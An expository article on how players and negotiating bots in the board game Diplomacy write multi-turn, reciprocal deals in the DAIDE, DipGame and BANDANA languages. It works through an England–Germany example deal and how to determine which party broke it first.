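# Reciprocal and multi-installment deals in Diplomacy: writing them as joint contracts and finding who defected first

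## How Diplomacy works and what a deal in installments looks like

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, set in Europe before the First World War. Allan B. Calhamer designed it in 1954, and it first went on sale in 1959. Each player controls one power: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. Chance plays no part once the players have drawn their countries. All units have the same strength, so a player can take a defended province only by using more units than the defender uses to hold it. Early in the game, this usually requires help from another player's units, so players spend much of the game bargaining.

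Many bargains concern only the coming turn, but a player may also give help now in return for a promise of repayment in a later season, such as support this autumn for a supply centre next year. A program that referees such a deal, or plays under it, needs the terms in a form it can check. If a later part fails, somebody also has to work out who broke the deal first, and that may not be the player whose breach is most obvious. Existing software represents the terms in different ways. BANDANA, a framework for programs that negotiate in Diplomacy, puts dated promises into one all-or-nothing deal. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) describes agents from DeepMind that agree on limits to their next moves.

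### The rules that a deal rests on

The map divides Europe and its seas into provinces, and no province can hold more than one unit. Armies move on land, and fleets move at sea and along coasts. Thirty-four provinces are supply centres. A power can keep one unit for each centre it controls, and it wins if it controls 18.

A game year has a Spring turn, a Fall turn and a Winter adjustment. Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), players talk for half an hour before the first turn and for 15 minutes before each later one. Then they secretly write an order for each of their units and reveal all the orders at once. A unit can hold its place, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit. A fleet at sea can also convoy an army across the water.

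Players may say anything they like, in private or in public, during the talks, which they call press. They may even sign documents, but nothing they say or sign binds them. Bachrach and Kramár call such promises "cheap talk", a term from game theory.

Players mostly trade support. A supporting unit gives up its own move and adds its strength to another unit's move or defence, so an attack with one support has strength two and beats an unsupported defender. A unit can give support only in a province that it could move to itself. Support for a move must also match the move the other player orders. If Germany supports an English fleet into Belgium and England sends the fleet to Holland, Germany's support order is wasted. A player can receive support without asking for it and cannot refuse it.

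An attack on a supporting unit cuts the support, even if the attack fails. The exception is an attack from the province into which the unit is giving support. That attack cuts the support only if it dislodges the supporting unit, forcing it to retreat or disband. When equally strong forces try to enter the same province, none of them gets in, and players call this a bounce.

Ownership of supply centres changes only after Fall. A power gains a centre by having a unit there when the Fall turn ends, and keeps it after the unit leaves, until another power's unit ends a Fall there. A fleet that enters Sweden in Spring and leaves in Fall does not gain it. In Winter, a power with more units than centres removes the surplus, and a power with fewer may build new units in empty home centres it still owns. Players write these orders without discussion. A centre gained in Fall 1901 can therefore give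 a power an extra unit in Spring 1902.

### England and Germany, 1901 to 1902

An example deal between England and Germany starts from the position after Spring 1901 in Renegade Game Studios' sample game. England has fleets in the North Sea and the Norwegian Sea. Germany has an army in Ruhr and a fleet in Denmark, and a Russian fleet is in the Gulf of Bothnia, next to Sweden. The two players agree on the following.

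| Phase | England | Germany | What they expect to come of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 1901 | Fleet in the North Sea moves to Belgium; fleet in the Norwegian Sea moves to Norway | Army in Ruhr supports the North Sea fleet into Belgium | England owns Belgium and Norway; Russia takes Sweden |
| Spring 1902 | Fleet stays in Norway; no attack on Germany | Fleet stays in Denmark; no attack on England | Both fleets are in place for the Fall |
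| Fall 1902 | Fleet in Norway supports Germany's fleet from Denmark into Sweden; England stays out of Sweden | Fleet in Denmark moves to Sweden | Germany owns Sweden |

The map allows all of this. The sample game includes orders from Ruhr to Belgium, from the Gulf of Bothnia to Sweden and from Denmark to Sweden, and in another of the rulebook's examples a fleet moves between Belgium and the North Sea. Norway and Sweden touch along their southern coast, so a fleet in one can support an attack on the other. *The Math of Adjudication*, Kruijswijk's article on how programs resolve orders, includes an example where a Russian fleet crosses the border between Norway and the Norwegian Sea in the opposite direction.

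The deal depends on Russia, which is not a party to it. The Russian fleet can enter Sweden in 1901 only if Germany lets it, because Germany's fleet in Denmark could also move to Sweden and bounce it. The Diplomatic Pouch's *A Look at Germany in 1901* recommends this threat as a way of keeping Russia from attacking Austria. Here Germany holds back and Russia takes the centre. A year later, Germany needs England's support because it takes a second unit to get Russia out.

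Each player gains one centre from the deal, but England gets its centre a year earlier. With Belgium and Norway, England has five centres and only three units after Fall 1901, so it builds two units that Winter and can use them throughout 1902. The unit that Germany can build for Sweden cannot move until Spring 1903.

A fleet that gives support does not move, so England's promise to stay out of Sweden matters only if England decides not to give the support. England's fleet could then move from Norway to Sweden, meet Germany's fleet there with equal strength, and keep it out.

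### What a player orders and what comes of it

An order is what a player tells a unit to do. The result is what happens when all the orders are resolved together, and the players in a deal control only some of those orders.

In Fall 1901 of the sample game, France can keep England out of Belgium even if Germany orders exactly what it promised. France has a fleet in Picardy and an army in Burgundy, and it sends the fleet to Belgium. Without support, that fleet would fail, with a strength of one against two for the English fleet and its German support. If the army in Burgundy supports the French fleet, the strengths are equal at two and nobody enters Belgium. If the army attacks Ruhr instead, it does not dislodge the German army there but cuts its support, so the English and French fleets bounce with a strength of one each.

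Germany can also gain its centre without England ordering the support. If Russia moves its fleet out of Sweden in Fall 1902 and no other unit tries to enter, Germany's fleet takes Sweden unaided.

Programs that resolve orders must also distinguish between an order and its outcome. Kruijswijk discusses a case in which an Italian army in Tunis has orders to move to Greece by convoy, while a Turkish fleet in Greece supports an attack on the convoying fleet. The army's order may cut the Turkish support whether or not the army lands.

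Orders are easy to check because they all become public when the players reveal them. Anyone can look up whether Germany's army in Ruhr supported the fleet into Belgium. But England wants the support only as a way to get Belgium, and no single order guarantees that. England must also make the matching move, and France must not oppose it with enough strength to block it. If the deal said "Germany will see to it that England owns Belgium after Fall 1901", Germany would be responsible for France's orders as well as its own. Some players might accept that risk in return for a larger concession. A written deal has to show whether Germany promised this result or only the order in the table.

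### Swaps, repayments, series and favours

The same pieces could also be used in a same-turn swap. Suppose that in Fall 1902 Germany's army in Ruhr supports England's fleet in Belgium against attack, while England's fleet in Norway supports a German move into Sweden. Both players write their orders in secret and reveal them together, so each must decide whether to cheat without knowing whether the other will. Neither owes the other anything once the turn is over.

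The deal in the table is a deferred repayment. Germany does its part in one Fall and England does its part in the next. The Spring 1902 truce is meant to keep the necessary fleets in position.

If the two players carried on, they would have an alternating series. Germany's fleet could sail from Sweden to the Gulf of Bothnia in Spring 1903 and support England's fleet from Norway into St Petersburg that Fall, in return for something in 1904. Each installment would then return the last favor and create a new one to be returned. Allies commonly make plans on this scale. The Diplomatic Pouch's *The Entente Cordiale* proposes a split for an alliance of England and France in which England gets Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Kiel, Holland and Berlin, and France gets Spain, Portugal, Tunis, Belgium, Munich and Venice. It starts much as the German deal does, with one ally (here England, using its North Sea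 fleet) helping the other into Belgium. After that, it lists only what each ally may have, without dates or whose turn it is to help, so for most of the plan neither ally could show that the other had missed an installment.

An open-ended favour is looser still. Germany helps England into Belgium, and England says it owes Germany a favour. The promise has no set date, unit or province. England may not even have asked for the help, since support needs no consent. England can say for years that the right moment has not come without quite breaking its word. A program could record the outstanding favour, but it could not check England's orders against it until the players agreed on the particulars.

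### Between one installment and the next

After Fall 1901, England has Belgium, but Germany is still relying on England's promise to do its part later. Nothing in the rules protects Germany if England breaks that promise.

By 1991, software let a Diplomacy player file orders in advance, but these did not commit the player to a deal. The Diplomatic Pouch's *Syntax for Orders* (1991) documents the commands of the Judge, a program that ran games by e-mail. A player could file orders for a future phase and make them conditional on where units stood. In Winter 1901 England could have told the Judge that in Fall 1902, if a German fleet was in Denmark, the fleet in Norway was to support it into Sweden. But England could delete or override this order at any time, and Germany would see neither the order nor its removal. The conditions were also too narrow for a deal, because they could test whether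 a certain unit stood in a certain province but not whether Germany had given its support the year before.

That same Winter, England builds its two new units without any discussion, and it may well choose fleets in London and Edinburgh. Germany would have reason to worry about two more English fleets so close to the North Sea. But England would have broken none of the deal's terms, because the deal forbids attacks and does not mention builds.

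Russia can do more damage. In the sample game it builds an army in St Petersburg in Winter 1901, and in Spring 1902 it sends the army to Norway with the support of its fleet in Sweden. The same orders would dislodge an English fleet sitting alone in Norway as the deal requires. England could then not give support from Norway in the Fall, and hardly anyone would call that a betrayal. But the fleet might retreat to the Skagerrak, the strait between Norway and Denmark, which also borders Sweden, and from there it could give Germany the same support. It is unclear whether England would still owe that support, since the table refers to the fleet in Norway and the players may never have thought about the question.

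Germany can also spoil its own repayment. Suppose that in Spring 1902 it breaks the terms by moving its fleet from Denmark to the Baltic Sea, and that in the Fall England's fleet in Norway does something other than give the promised support. Everybody will notice the missing support, and Germany will complain about it. But England promised to support a fleet moving from Denmark, and by the Fall there is no fleet there. Germany broke the deal first, in the Spring, and England may not have broken it at all.

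## DAIDE: a message language with dates, conditions and favours

England could send Germany the whole deal in one message if both players used the language of DAIDE, the Diplomacy AI Development Environment. Hobby programmers started DAIDE in 2002 so that programs (bots) could play Diplomacy against each other and against people. David Norman's *The Diplomacy AI Development Environment (DAIDE) Project* describes a central server that runs the game, and each bot connects to it to send orders and negotiate. Norman modelled the language on an older one by Danny Loeb of the University of Bordeaux, who wanted to study negotiation without first teaching computers English. Loeb's *Challenges in Multi-Player Gaming by Computers* reports that this older language could express nearly all the ideas in transcripts of real Diplomacy negotiations.

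A DAIDE message consists of three-letter tokens and brackets. *Diplomacy AI Development Environment Message Syntax* introduces the tokens in levels, numbered in tens from 0 to 130, and each level includes everything below it. Level 0 has only orders and results. Bots can propose peace and alliances from level 10, propose particular orders from level 20, and put a date on a promise from level 90. Every game has a fixed level, so a bot that understands only simple proposals can still play against more advanced ones.

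### The tokens for a deferred deal

A bot makes an offer by sending PRP ("propose") followed by a promise or a group of promises. The other powers accept by sending YES with the same text. A deal like England's and Germany's mainly needs the following tokens.

| Token | Level | Meaning | When it applies, if undated |
|---|---|---|---|
| XDO (order) | 20 | A unit will receive this order | The next turn that allows such an order |
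| DMZ (powers) (provinces) | 20 | The powers keep out of the provinces | From now on |
| AND (promise) (promise) | 30 | The parties accept or reject all the promises together | As for each promise |
| SCD (power centres) | 40 | The power is to have these supply centres | Some time in the future |
| OCC (unit) | 40 | A unit is to stand in a certain province | Some time in the future |
| FOR (turn) (promise) | 90 | The promise applies in that turn, or in every turn of a range | Always dated |
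| IFF (condition) THN (message) ELS (message) | 100 | The condition decides which message applies | As for each message |
| XOY (power) (power) | 110 | The first power owes the second a favour | Not stated |

Powers use XDO to promise an order, and SCD or OCC to promise a result. If the deal included SCD (ENG BEL) for Fall 1901, England would be promised ownership of Belgium, but the deal would not specify which power must deliver it. With XDO, Germany only has to order its army in Ruhr to give the support. After each turn, the server reports every order with a code for its result. If France attacks Ruhr and cuts the support, the code is CUT, but the report still shows that Germany gave the order.

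SCD works well for long-range plans. The split of centres in *The Entente Cordiale* fits on one line, though it is no more precise in DAIDE than in English: `SCD (ENG NWY SWE DEN KIE HOL BER) (FRA SPA POR TUN BEL MUN VEN)`.

### The deal as one message

England can propose the running deal like this:

```
PRP (AND
  (FOR (FAL 1901) (AND
    (XDO ((ENG FLT NTH) MTO BEL))
    (XDO ((ENG FLT NWG) MTO NWY))
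    (XDO ((GER AMY RUH) SUP (ENG FLT NTH) MTO BEL))))
  (FOR (SPR 1902) (AND
    (PCE (ENG GER))
    (XDO ((ENG FLT NWY) HLD))
    (XDO ((GER FLT DEN) HLD))))
  (FOR (FAL 1902) (AND
    (XDO ((ENG FLT NWY) SUP (GER FLT DEN) MTO SWE))
    (XDO ((GER FLT DEN) MTO SWE))
    (NOT (XDO ((ENG FLT NWY) MTO SWE))))))
```

MTO means "move to", SUP "support" and HLD "hold". PCE means peace, which normally has no end date, but here FOR limits it to Spring 1902. HLD is slightly stricter than the original terms, since a fleet that supports another unit also stays where it is.

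The message fits DAIDE's formal grammar in any game at level 90 or above. A FOR may not contain another FOR, so each of the three dates needs its own FOR directly under the outer AND.

Replacing the last line with DMZ (ENG) (SWE) would contradict the deal, because a DMZ also forbids the named powers to support any unit into the province, and England has promised Germany that support. Jason van Hal, who wrote the bot Albert, lists such support as a breach in his notes, *Coding Press*. Ruling out an English unit in Sweden with NOT and OCC would not work either, because an English fleet could move to Sweden and bounce Germany's fleet without occupying the province. The last line forbids the move itself, but only for the fleet in Norway. Any other English unit that could reach Sweden would need its own line.

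The same tokens can cover England's builds in Winter 1901, which the original deal left open. `FOR (WIN 1901) (NOT (XDO ((ENG FLT EDI) BLD)))` would keep England from building a fleet in Edinburgh.

Retreats are harder to deal with. DAIDE identifies a unit by its power, type and province. If Russia drives England's fleet from Norway to the Skagerrak, ENG FLT NWY no longer exists, and the server will reject an order to it as "no such unit". The players could foresee this and use ORR ("or") to add the same support from the Skagerrak as an alternative. Otherwise, the message leaves it unclear whether England still owes anything.

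### "I pay only if you paid"

Because the proposal joins its parts with AND, Germany must accept or refuse them all together. The AND does not make one installment depend on another. If Germany accepts and then withholds its support in Fall 1901, the text still requires England to give its support in Fall 1902.

A deal cannot contain IFF, the token that seems to fit here, because in the grammar IFF begins a message of its own. THN and ELS must therefore also introduce messages, usually proposals. In DAIDE's own example, which concerns the same stretch of coast, England tells Russia that if Russia does not build a fleet on the north coast of St Petersburg, England proposes to support Russia's fleet into Sweden. Otherwise, England insists on supporting Germany's fleet from Denmark instead.

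Following this pattern, England could write to Germany:

```
IFF (FOR (FAL 1901) (XDO ((GER AMY RUH) SUP (ENG FLT NTH) MTO BEL)))
THN (PRP (FOR (FAL 1902) (XDO ((ENG FLT NWY) SUP (GER FLT DEN) MTO SWE))))
```

This is valid, but it takes England's repayment out of the joint deal and makes it a separate proposal that depends on Germany's support. The grammar lets Germany answer YES to the whole message, and two programmers could decide to treat that as a conditional agreement. But DAIDE's rules explain what YES means only for ordinary proposals and for INS, a more forceful kind, so another programmer's bot might interpret it differently. Loeb's older language was more direct. In Loeb's example, France makes the peace itself conditional, telling England that there will be peace if England keeps out of Paris, Brest and Marseilles, and no peace otherwise.

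DAIDE's ban on putting conditions inside promises has a loophole. From level 120, a FOR can contain a promise to send a message, and that message can contain an IFF and a further FOR. England could promise to send Germany a conditional proposal in Spring 1902, but Germany would then have only a promise of a proposal, which is worth less than a promise of support.

A better way to link the installments inside the deal is to use ORR:

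```
ORR (FOR (FAL 1901) (NOT (XDO ((GER AMY RUH) SUP (ENG FLT NTH) MTO BEL))))
    (FOR (FAL 1902) (XDO ((ENG FLT NWY) SUP (GER FLT DEN) MTO SWE)))
```

In words, either Germany does not give its support in 1901 or England gives its support in 1902. This is logically the same as "if Germany supports England, England supports Germany". The players would replace England's unconditional promise of support with this clause and keep Germany's promise as a separate clause.

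Germany's promise and the ORR clause are both true only if both powers give their support, just as with two unconditional promises. A program that checks only the deal as a whole therefore gets the same result for both versions. But if a program checks each clause and Germany fails to give its support, Germany's promise is broken and the ORR clause is satisfied, so England has broken nothing.

If Germany gives its support in 1901 and England does not keep its side of the deal, both halves of the ORR clause are false. The clause does not indicate which power is responsible, and a simple checker could even count Germany's support as one of the failures. DAIDE has no way to mark the clause as England's promise to Germany, so the programmers would have to agree to read clauses of this form that way.

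### Favours without a date

XOY is for a player who wants help now and does not yet know how to repay it. England could ask for the support into Belgium and offer only a debt in return:

```
PRP (AND (XDO ((GER AMY RUH) SUP (ENG FLT NTH) MTO BEL)) (XOY (ENG) (GER)))
```

The XOY token has no place for an amount or a due date. DAIDE leaves the amount to the context, so England owes whatever Germany's support was worth. Under a strict reading of DAIDE's rules, the debt would last only one turn, because that is the default for promises and the description of XOY gives no other duration. That cannot be the intention, since XOY is meant for returning a favour later.

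DAIDE also has no token for settling a debt. The closest is NAR, which cancels an earlier arrangement. In Fall 1902, Germany could propose that England support Germany's fleet into Sweden and that both cancel the debt. But the debt would end when England answered YES, before it had ordered the support.

Players who know what the repayment should be but not when it will suit them can use CHO, available from level 50, which requires a certain number of promises from a list. For example, England could promise to support Germany's fleet exactly once, in either Fall 1902 or Fall 1903. A FOR covering both years would require the support in every turn of the range.

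### How agreements begin, change and end

An agreement takes effect when every power that received the proposal has accepted it. Each power must send its acceptance to all the parties, and the server guarantees that everyone sees the messages in the same order. A power can withdraw its proposal or its YES with CCL ("cancel") until the last acceptance arrives, after which CCL has no effect.

If a power accepts late, the dates still count from the turn of the proposal. If England proposes an undated support order in Spring and Germany accepts in Fall, they have agreed to an order for a turn that has already passed. Under DAIDE's rules, powers should not make such agreements, nor accept a proposal that somebody has already breached. The second rule protects England if Germany leaves the proposal unanswered, withholds its support in Fall 1901, and then tries to accept in time to receive England's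 help in return in 1902. It does not help if Germany accepts and then breaks its promise.

When two agreements conflict, the later one takes precedence. This lets England and Germany revise their deal, but the rule does not require both agreements to have the same parties. Taken literally, it would let England escape its promise to Germany by later promising Russia the opposite. Programmers presumably did not intend that, and a referee would do better to apply the rule only to changes that all the original parties accept.

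DAIDE also doesn't specify how much of the older agreement survives, so Van Hal had to decide this for Albert. In *Coding Press*, a new arrangement replaces a conflicting one if it lasts at least as long. A shorter one is only an exception, and when it ends, the old arrangement applies again in full. So a one-turn permission to enter a demilitarized zone would leave the zone in place for later turns. But if both powers cancel a replacement, the older terms do not return. In Van Hal's example, England and France agree that England will have Holland, then agree that France will have it. If they cancel the second agreement, they have no agreement about Holland.

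The token FCT ("fact") usually passes on information, but DAIDE also lists it as a way for a power to override an earlier agreement on its own. In Summer 1902, England could use it to announce that its fleet in Norway would not support Germany's fleet that Fall. This would warn Germany, but DAIDE has no rule for deciding whether England has broken the deal or legitimately ended it.

This point needs careful reading because old and new wording run together in a copy of the document on a server at Delft University of Technology. The grammar gives the level of FCT as "610", but the main text introduces the token at level 10, so an editor must have changed 60 to 10. The version number, "0.178", is probably 0.17 corrected to 0.18, and the date mixes September 2009 with March 2010. The editor was also changing "offer" to "arrangement" but left "offer" in parts of the grammar, where "future_offer"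 is the name for whatever may go inside a FOR.

The server does not enforce these agreements or keep a list of them. A bot that rejoins a saved game can ask for the position and the orders of past turns, but it must have saved its own record of the negotiations. For a two-year deal, England and Germany would both have to keep the text and the acceptances.

### Accusations and answers

At level 80, a power can accuse another of going back on its word. If England does not give its support in Fall 1902, Germany can ask England to explain its moves by sending EXP ("explain") with that date and the text of England's earlier proposal.

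England can answer YES to admit the conflict without explaining it, REJ to deny having sent the proposal, or IDK to claim that its moves and its message do not conflict. It can also send BWX to refuse to answer, or SRY to apologise. After a YES or a refusal, the accuser will often insist on ending the peace.

None of these answers lets England reply that Germany broke the deal first, by moving its fleet out of Denmark in Spring 1902. IDK comes closest, but England's orders do differ from the text of the deal. England can accuse Germany in turn, with EXP (SPR 1902) and a copy of Germany's YES. The dates would then show that England's complaint is about the earlier turn. DAIDE has no token for saying that the first breach was the reason for the second, and no rule for deciding between the two complaints.

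Norman found the same kind of gap when he tested the language. In Burgess's *Diplomacy World Interview with David Norman*, Norman describes a game between seven people who could negotiate only in DAIDE. They composed messages from English menus, and the software translated these messages into tokens. Most of the problems were questions that players could ask but could not answer the way they wanted. Norman does not say which questions these were.

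### What bots used in practice

That game was still the only one in the full language at the time of the interview, around 2007. Of the ten bots Norman counted, seven could not negotiate and three could negotiate only at the two lowest levels, 10 and 20. Most programmers were working on tactics and expected to add negotiation later. In *A Testbed for Multiagent Systems*, Fabregues and Sierra (2009) wrote that bots almost never used any level other than 0.

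Albert got somewhat further. *Albert v6.0* (2013), the bot's release history, shows that Albert began with peace proposals alone. Van Hal later added alliances and demilitarized zones, then AND and ORR, and finally orders. By March 2013, Albert covered levels 10 to 30. It could request and offer support, and it would consider proposals with AND or ORR but never sent them. It could also lie by answering YES to an enemy's proposal that it would otherwise have rejected. FOR, IFF, XOY and EXP appear neither in the release history nor in van Hal's notes on the tokens Albert understood.

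England could not have made the running deal with such a bot. Under DAIDE's rules, a bot that receives a message it cannot handle should reply HUH, mark the first token it does not understand (here FOR), and list the tokens it does know. England would then have to propose one turn at a time. Germany would give its support in Fall 1901 with no agreement about Fall 1902, either for nothing or in the unspoken hope that England would return the favour.

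Later researchers adopted parts of DAIDE. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024) lists SillyNegoBot and DipBlue alongside Albert as bots that followed DAIDE when negotiating. Other researchers gave up fixed syntax. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) contrasts DAIDE with Cicero, a 2022 program that used a language model to negotiate in ordinary English.

The full language has since gained a working parser, though. SHADE-AI's *DAIDE++*, written in Python, covers all levels up to 130 and raises an error if a message does not fit the grammar. SHADE-AI bears the name of SHADE, which TACC, a computing centre in Texas, describes as a project in which seven teams built bots for negotiation and alliance formation. A parser like this can check that the England–Germany message is well formed, but checking whether the two powers keep the deal would take a separate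 program.

### DipGame's language

Fabregues and Sierra, at the Spanish research institute IIIA-CSIC, wanted a language that researchers could also use outside Diplomacy. Their framework, DipGame, kept DAIDE's system for orders and results but had its own negotiation language with eight levels. The language separated general ideas, such as agreeing and committing, from Diplomacy terms, which researchers could replace with another vocabulary (Fabregues and Sierra, 2011, *DipGame*).

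At level 1, a deal is either a shared agreement or a series of commitments. Each commitment names the power that makes it, the power that receives it, and its content. DAIDE's XDO names only a unit and an order, so the reader has to infer who is making the promise from the unit's owner. The next levels let players share information, ask questions and express feelings. Dates first appear at level 6, where both the commitment and the action in it can have a time. A semicolon can also join two actions in sequence, but this does not make the second depend on the first.

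The grammar of level 6 has no token for "if", but it allows "and" and "not" inside a commitment, and these are enough to build a condition. With short names for the two support orders, England's promise could look like this:

```
Commit(eng, ger,
  ¬(Do(support_belgium, ⟨fal, 1901⟩) ∧ ¬Do(support_sweden, ⟨fal, 1902⟩)), t)
```

England commits to Germany that if Germany gives its support in 1901, England will give its own in 1902. The content matches the ORR clause in DAIDE, but the commitment also names England as the power that owes it. If Germany gives its support and England does not, it is clear that England broke its promise.

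Few players could have used this in practice. DipGame had a parser for all eight levels of the language, but the tool that translated people's typed sentences covered only level 1. negoBot, the negotiating bot that Fabregues and Sierra described in 2009, also covered only level 1. *BANDANA*, IIIA-CSIC's extension of DipGame, uses a simpler language.

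## BANDANA: dated promises in one all-or-nothing deal

BANDANA has only two kinds of promise. A power can promise to give a particular order, or a group of powers can promise to keep out of certain provinces. Each promise has its own date, so England and Germany can put nearly all of their two-year deal into one proposal. Unlike DAIDE, BANDANA has a program called the Notary that checks every new deal against the earlier ones before it takes effect.

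BANDANA 2.0 came out in March 2022, according to the project's home page, IIIA-CSIC's *BAsic eNvironment for Diplomacy playing Automated Negotiating Agents*. This version includes a new game server and all the agents from three Diplomacy competitions held between 2017 and 2019. Tan's *Agent Madoff* (2019) describes one of those agents and the framework from a competitor's perspective.

### The definitions, and the deal written in them

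An order commitment is a promise that a unit will receive a certain order in a certain turn:

```
oc = (y, φ, o)
```

Here y is the year, φ is the phase (Spring or Fall) and o is the order. A demilitarized zone has four parts:

```
dmz = (y, φ, A, B)
```

A demilitarized zone bars the powers in A from occupying or moving to any province in B during phase φ of year y. A deal is a non-empty set of order commitments, demilitarized zones, or both. The other powers involved must accept or reject the whole set. If Germany likes only half of what England offers, it has to propose that half as a new deal.

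In this form, with DAIDE's abbreviations for the provinces, the running deal has seven order commitments and three demilitarized zones:

```
(1901, Fall,   ENG fleet NTH moves to BEL)
(1901, Fall,   ENG fleet NWG moves to NWY)
(1901, Fall,   GER army RUH supports ENG fleet NTH to BEL)

(1902, Spring, ENG fleet NWY holds)
(1902, Spring, GER fleet DEN holds)
(1902, Spring, {ENG}, {BER, DEN, KIE, MUN, RUH})
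(1902, Spring, {GER}, {BEL, EDI, LON, LVP, NWY})

(1902, Fall,   ENG fleet NWY supports GER fleet DEN to SWE)
(1902, Fall,   GER fleet DEN moves to SWE)
(1902, Fall,   {ENG}, {SWE})
```

The last line works better than a DAIDE DMZ, which would conflict with England's promise of support. BANDANA's zones, as Tan describes them, rule out only occupying the province or moving to it. The line also covers every English unit, including any fleet England builds in the meantime.

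The truce of Spring 1902 is harder to write. BANDANA has no token for peace, so the players have to list the provinces each will leave alone, and do so in Fall 1901, before they know who will own what. The lists above contain the centres each power expects to have, plus Ruhr, where Germany's army stands, but they do not protect an English fleet at sea. And if France keeps England out of Belgium in Fall 1901, Germany must still stay out of Belgium the next Spring, although that promise would then protect France.

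### What the set cannot express

The trouble with Belgium arises because BANDANA cannot express conditions. Germany cannot promise to leave Belgium alone *if England owns it*, and England cannot promise its support in 1902 *if Germany gave its own in 1901*. Players could work around the lack of conditions with ORR in DAIDE, or with "and" and "not" in DipGame's more advanced language. A BANDANA deal can join its promises only with "and", and it can forbid only a unit's presence in a province or a move to one.

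The set also does not record which promise was made in return for which. Germany's support comes a year before England's, but England's Fall 1902 support could just as well be in return for Germany's hold in Spring. This matters little while everyone keeps their promises, but once someone fails to keep one, a reader cannot tell which of the remaining promises depended on it.

England also cannot promise a result in BANDANA, such as German ownership of Sweden, though DAIDE's SCD could state that result as an aim. The most England can offer is to order the support and stay out of Sweden, even if Germany would give more in return for a guarantee.

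Since φ can only be Spring or Fall, the players also cannot agree on where England will build its two new units in Winter. They cannot agree on retreats either, because those take place in Summer and Autumn. Tan lists four kinds of order for the Spring and Fall phases: moving, holding, supporting a move and supporting a hold. An agent therefore cannot use this list to promise a convoy.

### A promise for a fleet that has not arrived

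England has no fleet in Norway when the two players make the deal. It can still promise that a fleet there will give support in Fall 1902, because an order in BANDANA's code names a power, a type of unit and a place rather than a particular piece on the board.

So if England loses the first fleet and later moves another one to Norway, the promise applies to the second fleet too. If the first fleet instead retreats to the Skagerrak, the deal does not cover its support from there, and the players cannot add that order as an alternative, though they could in DAIDE.

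Whether England can keep the promise depends on the position in Fall 1902, so an agent has to check the board again then.

### From the proposal to the orders

Suppose England's agent sends the ten promises to Germany's agent in Fall 1901. Germany's agent can accept or reject them. The deal is concluded only after every power involved has accepted it and the Notary has confirmed that it is consistent with the deals those powers have already made.

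In Tan's example of an inconsistency, France has agreed to move a unit from Belgium to Holland, so it cannot make another deal to move the same unit from Belgium to Picardy. If the Notary finds no such conflict, it sends a confirmation to the powers in the deal, and they then have an agreement.

This check helps a player who is still waiting for the other side to do its part. Suppose Russia approaches England in Summer 1902 and offers it a good deal for the same fleet's help in defending Sweden that Fall. England's fleet cannot follow both orders, so the Notary would not confirm the new deal. Under DAIDE's rules, the later agreement takes precedence, so England might have used Russia's offer to get out of its promise to Germany. The check also makes deals harder to revise. If England and Germany both decide that support from another province would be better, their new deal could conflict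 with their old one and fail the same check.

The consistency check compares promises with each other. Before an agent chooses its orders for a turn, it can run a separate validity test to see whether a confirmed deal is still possible in the current position. In Fall 1902, England's agent would use this test to check whether England still has a fleet in Norway to give the support.

After the orders are revealed, BANDANA passes each agent the other powers' orders, one at a time. The agent can use them to check whether its partners kept their word. In Fall 1901, England's agent would look for an order for Germany's army in Ruhr to support the North Sea fleet into Belgium. The agent's programmer has to write the code that makes this comparison and remembers the result until Fall 1902.

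### The manual's two examples

BANDANA's manual discusses two deals that span more than one turn. In the first, a power promises support from Belgium but can no longer give it by the time it is due. Agents need the validity test because a promise can be sensible when the Notary confirms it and impossible a turn later.

England's promise of support from Norway can fail in the same way if Russia drives the fleet out. Germany has already done its part by then, and the deal gives it no substitute or compensation. The all-or-nothing rule does not help, since it governs how powers accept a deal. The definition of a deal does not specify what should happen to the other promises when one becomes impossible. An agent might drop only that promise or the whole deal. The choice can matter a lot to Germany, because if England's fleet is driven out, dropping only the support still leaves England bound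 to stay out of Sweden.

The second example is an exchange in which one player's part concerns Bohemia and Galicia and the other's concerns Tyrolia and Venice. If one player doesn't do its part in Spring, the manual allows the other to ignore its own part in Fall.

That rule would give England the protection it would want against a Germany that takes the promise of Sweden and then withholds its support in Belgium. But the rule is advice to programmers, not a term of the deal. The two promises are separate members of a set, and a checker that had only the set would record a breach by the second player in Fall. One programmer may follow the advice, while another writes an agent that performs every promise regardless. A third may treat any small lapse in Spring as a reason to drop everything owed in Fall. All three could sign the same deal without finding out that they understood it differently.

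### Two regimes: deals that bind and deals that do not

The framework does not enforce deals. After the Notary confirms England's promise, England's agent can still send the server a different order for the fleet in Norway, and the server will carry it out. Confirmation means that the parties agreed and their promises are consistent.

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), an annual contest for negotiating programs, used BANDANA under stricter conditions when it added a Diplomacy league in 2017. Competitors wrote only the negotiating part of the agent. Every agent chose its orders with the same tactical module, taken from D-Brane, an earlier Diplomacy agent from IIIA-CSIC. Tan explains that this module always obeyed the agent's deals, so nobody could gain by cheating.

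Because deals in the league are binding, England would not need a condition to protect itself, as it might elsewhere. If Germany signs the deal, its army will support the fleet into Belgium, so England can safely promise its own support outright.

The module can obey a promise only if the unit is there to carry it out, so Germany still risks Russia taking Norway. Without the promise to hold in Spring 1902, England could send the fleet elsewhere and make its own repayment impossible. A binding deal also restricts the player who must perform later. England's fleet has to spend Spring 1902 in Norway even if a better use for it turns up, and competitors had to judge in 1901 whether Belgium was worth that restriction.

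Agents built for one regime may do badly in the other. In the league, an agent had no reason to check the orders it received for broken promises or to assess whether a partner was honest, so Tan left deceit out of Agent Madoff. Paired with a tactical module that could break deals, Madoff would make promises without checking whether the other side was likely to keep theirs.

### Why Sweden is worth nothing in Fall 1901

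D-Brane's tactical module looks for the orders that gain the most supply centres in the current round. A negotiating agent can ask it for the best plan under a given set of promises and compare the number of centres with and without a deal. This is a natural way to judge a same-turn swap, but it misjudges a deferred repayment.

Germany's fleet in Denmark should gain Denmark in Fall 1901 with or without the deal. If the army in Ruhr has no centre to take, Germany's count is one either way. England's promise of Sweden doesn't change the count, since any gain from it would come a year later. The count would also be one if England offered nothing, or help with three centres instead of one.

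Now suppose that the army in Ruhr could take Holland that Fall. If the army supports England instead, Germany's count falls from two to one. A patient player might give up Holland for a good enough offer in 1902, especially if Holland will still be available then, but an agent that relies on the module's count will always refuse.

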